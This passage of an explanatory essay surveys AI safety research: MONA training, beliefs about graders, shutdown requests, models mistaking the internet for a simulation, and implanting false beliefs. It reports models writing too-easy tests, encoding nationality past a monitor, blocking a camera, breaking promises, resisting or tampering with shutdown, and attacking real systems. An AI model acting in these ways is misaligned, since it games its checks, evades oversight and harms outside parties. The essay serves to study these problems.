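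$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

MONA credits the choice only with

$$r^I_t + r^A_t,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

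The paper uses causal influence diagrams to compare the two methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an instrumental control incentive over every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current state, reward and approval.

In one of the paper's experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the task. For example, if the task is to sum a list of numbers, ten tests whose lists all sum to zero are correct, but a program that always returns zero passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits such tests with the points that the code later earns, and the model learned to write tests that were too easy. Its code scored well on these tests but badly on a separate set of good ones. With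 the same ratings, the model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject them. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, so it could still use nationality when it made the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model performed the same after the change, and was about as accurate as a model can be without using nationality.

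The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent can score only once unless it first blocks the camera's view, which lets it score twice. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so blocking the camera adds 1 to the reward and at most 0.5 in step penalties.

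*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original project's released data. A neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while one trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

### The overseer's beliefs

For the robot with the stop button, covering the button raises the expected reward from 8 to 10, minus 1 for fitting the cover. The extra 2 arrives after the robot has fitted the cover, so training under MONA doesn't credit that action with it. If the overseer gives no approval for covering the button, the action scores −1 and training discourages it. Training does this whatever the robot's network represents about buttons, so an omission, merge or misplacement in that representation does no harm.

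The robot can still learn to cover its button if the overseer makes the same errors. Suppose the overseer is a learned model that predicts the shift's pay from the state of the panel. It predicts 8 for a bare panel and 10 for a covered one, so it rates the cover at 2. Covering the button now scores 2 − 1 = 1, and training teaches the robot to do it. The overseer's model has no variable for stopping, which has the same effect here as it did when the robot did the planning.

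An experiment in *MONA* shows how approval can reintroduce behaviour that the design was meant to prevent. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the rater's judgement with the result when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The model in training learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to that tone. *MONA* concludes that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it achieves.

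An agent may then try to make its plan seem better than it is. For example, the robot could describe the cover as protection against dust. MONA doesn't remove this incentive, and the paper warns that letting agents explain their actions before the overseer rates them could make such one-step cheating more likely. MONA also can't prevent other one-step tricks, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers.

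Learning the approval signal is difficult too. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox with small classifiers trained on examples of intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails rarely gets the opportunity to cheat.

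Even with a good overseer, an agent trained with MONA also won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for current systems. MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model that acquired a goal in some other way could still carry out a multi-step plan to achieve it.

### Systems that don't know about shutdown

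MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plans with a learned model that predicts rewards and values. People can switch it off at any time, partly because its model leaves out the possibility of being switched off and partly because it has no way to stop them. The omission is harmless, as it is for the robot whose model leaves out what the cover does.

Engineers can't expect the same ignorance from a language model, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including discussions of how companies train, test and shut down AI systems. This text can affect what the model does as well as what it can discuss.

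Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, demonstrated this with synthetic document finetuning. In this method, researchers have one language model write thousands of articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as true, then train another model to predict that text. Højmark and colleagues used documents about what earns reward from the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's answers in training. They left out descriptions of how AI models behave so that the trained model would have no behaviour to copy.

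Their experiments, like the others described below, don't test any of the four belief-dependent designs. They show that language models can have wrong beliefs about the things those designs refer to, such as the source of reward or a request to shut down. MONA's experiments come closer to a direct test, because they cut a path in the training signal, but they don't test an agent that plans with a faulty model.

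### Beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model on different documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They applied this to two checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Both came from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

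| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. If engineers changed the real grader, the model might keep acting on its old belief until training corrected it. The formal version of current-reward-function optimisation doesn't have this problem, because the agent's program applies the current reward function directly.

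The experiment needed documents about two parties because a belief about one can spread to the other. In an earlier version, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about a single party's preferences. They trained one test model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. A designer who edited a model's belief about the grader could also change its beliefs about users, even if the model has separate variables for the two.

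The method also works only if the model's concept of the grader matches the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues expect this match for graders, users and developers, since representing all three is useful to a capable model. Many other things that a safety design might refer to, such as a particular relay, don't naturally come up in a language model's training.

Some models reason about their reward process without any special documents. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied this in o3 and newer models. OpenAI reports that the models reasoned more about how a scenario was graded or overseen over part of their capabilities training. Højmark and colleagues note that models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards, although further training usually reduces these mistakes.

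### Requests to shut down

A shutdown request can fail because the model doubts that it is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing programming work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check each request's digital signature to see whether it came from a trusted operator. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the source of the recordings. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any one source, at 11.7%.

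In a smaller set of trials without the signature check, this rate rose to 47.5%. For Anthropic's Fable 5 on the same tasks, it rose from 0% to 23%. Doubt about the sender may not explain the whole increase, because the version with the check also named a trusted operator and included a reminder with every request.

The opposite mistake, obeying a fake shutdown request, also occurred. When the researchers hid fake requests in files that the models read during a task, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. A utility-indifferent agent would have the same difficulty, because a penalty large enough to make it obey requests it doubts would also make it obey some fake ones.

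Other models believed they had to stop soon rather than immediately. One model, after a warning that it had nearly used up its token budget and an order to stop, wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly. Some models continued even after the check had confirmed the request. In recordings of real developers' work, confirmed requests accounted for 61% of the non-compliant responses, so a correct belief about the sender didn't guarantee a shutdown. These figures cover only what a model does once a request arrives, so a model that had manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant.

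An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tests whether models will prevent their own shutdown when they can reach the shutdown mechanism. Some models tampered with it to finish their tasks. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), models resisted more often when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers usually put their most authoritative instructions.

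*Revisiting the shutdown problem* is more sceptical. It argues that the results for most of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance, and that clearer instructions can reduce the resistance that does appear. If a model stops once it understands the instruction, it may have kept running earlier because of a misunderstanding rather than a goal of staying on. Until someone finds the right wording, though, the model fails to stop in either case.

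### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

A model can also be wrong about whether its actions have real effects. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during tests. The models were told in the evaluation's instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

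Claude Mythos 5 recognised that its starting environment was simulated, but it kept describing its surroundings as simulated after it reached the real internet. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. The September assessment says this claim was too strong because it rested on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

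To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, the researchers showed each output from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation after 72% of its actions and didn't address the question after the rest.

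Mythos 5 tended to treat realistic details as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. If it had added up the evidence as it arrived, even a strong initial belief should have given way. Suppose an agent starts 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees ten independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the internet is real rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, or a probability of about 91%.

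The researchers also paused the recording at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%.

Changing what the model said about its surroundings had little effect on its actions. The researchers replayed the moment before it committed to the plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then said the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, as it had without the new evidence. It abandoned its original route only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

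Mythos 5 could distinguish real systems from simulated ones, but its actions depended very little on the distinction. Finding and correcting the right variable in its network might not have made the model safe. Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. A reminder of which systems the task covered made the model stop in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

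Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly concluded that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so correcting this belief did help. A third model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It later realised its error and stopped, although in most replays from that point it carried on.

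### Implanting false beliefs

Some safety designs would be easier to build if engineers could deliberately give a model a false belief. For instance, an oracle that believed nobody would read its answers would have no reason to influence readers. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) studied how deeply language models hold implanted beliefs. It tested whether a model uses the false claim in related tasks, keeps the belief when challenged, and represents the claim in its activations the same way as things it knows.

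Researchers implanted 24 false claims in the language model Llama 3.3 70B by three methods. Stating a claim in a persuasive prompt worked well in ordinary tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim under questioning. Editing the network's stored facts failed to produce a coherent belief. Synthetic document finetuning worked best. A model trained this way to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used that temperature when it wrote software for an oven. Such models also usually defended plausible claims when another model argued against them. Asking a reasoning model to think for longer made almost no difference.

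Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text stating that law, it correctly identified the law as false. A safety evaluator who only posed physics problems would have concluded that the model believed the claim.

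Finetuning also requires a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief if it relied on the claim without mentioning where the claim came from. On simple questions about claims that the model hadn't seen in training, 9% of answers showed belief before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The model's activations also showed little sign that it treated the tagged claims as false.

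When a user said twice that reliable sources disagreed, the model gave up its claims more often than models finetuned on documents about a single claim did. Sutradhar and Roger then added training that penalised any mention of the prompt, which raised the measured rate on several tests. They acknowledge that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without strengthening its belief in the claims.

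An oracle's belief that nobody reads its answers would be a belief about its own situation. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim to have implanted such beliefs, because a model that acts on a statement about its situation may only be going along with what it was told. In their first trials, putting these statements between the tags worked no better than putting them in an ordinary system prompt. The oracle's belief would also contradict something the model knows well, that people ask questions to read the answers. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs that conflict with basic knowledge were the most likely to give way under scrutiny.
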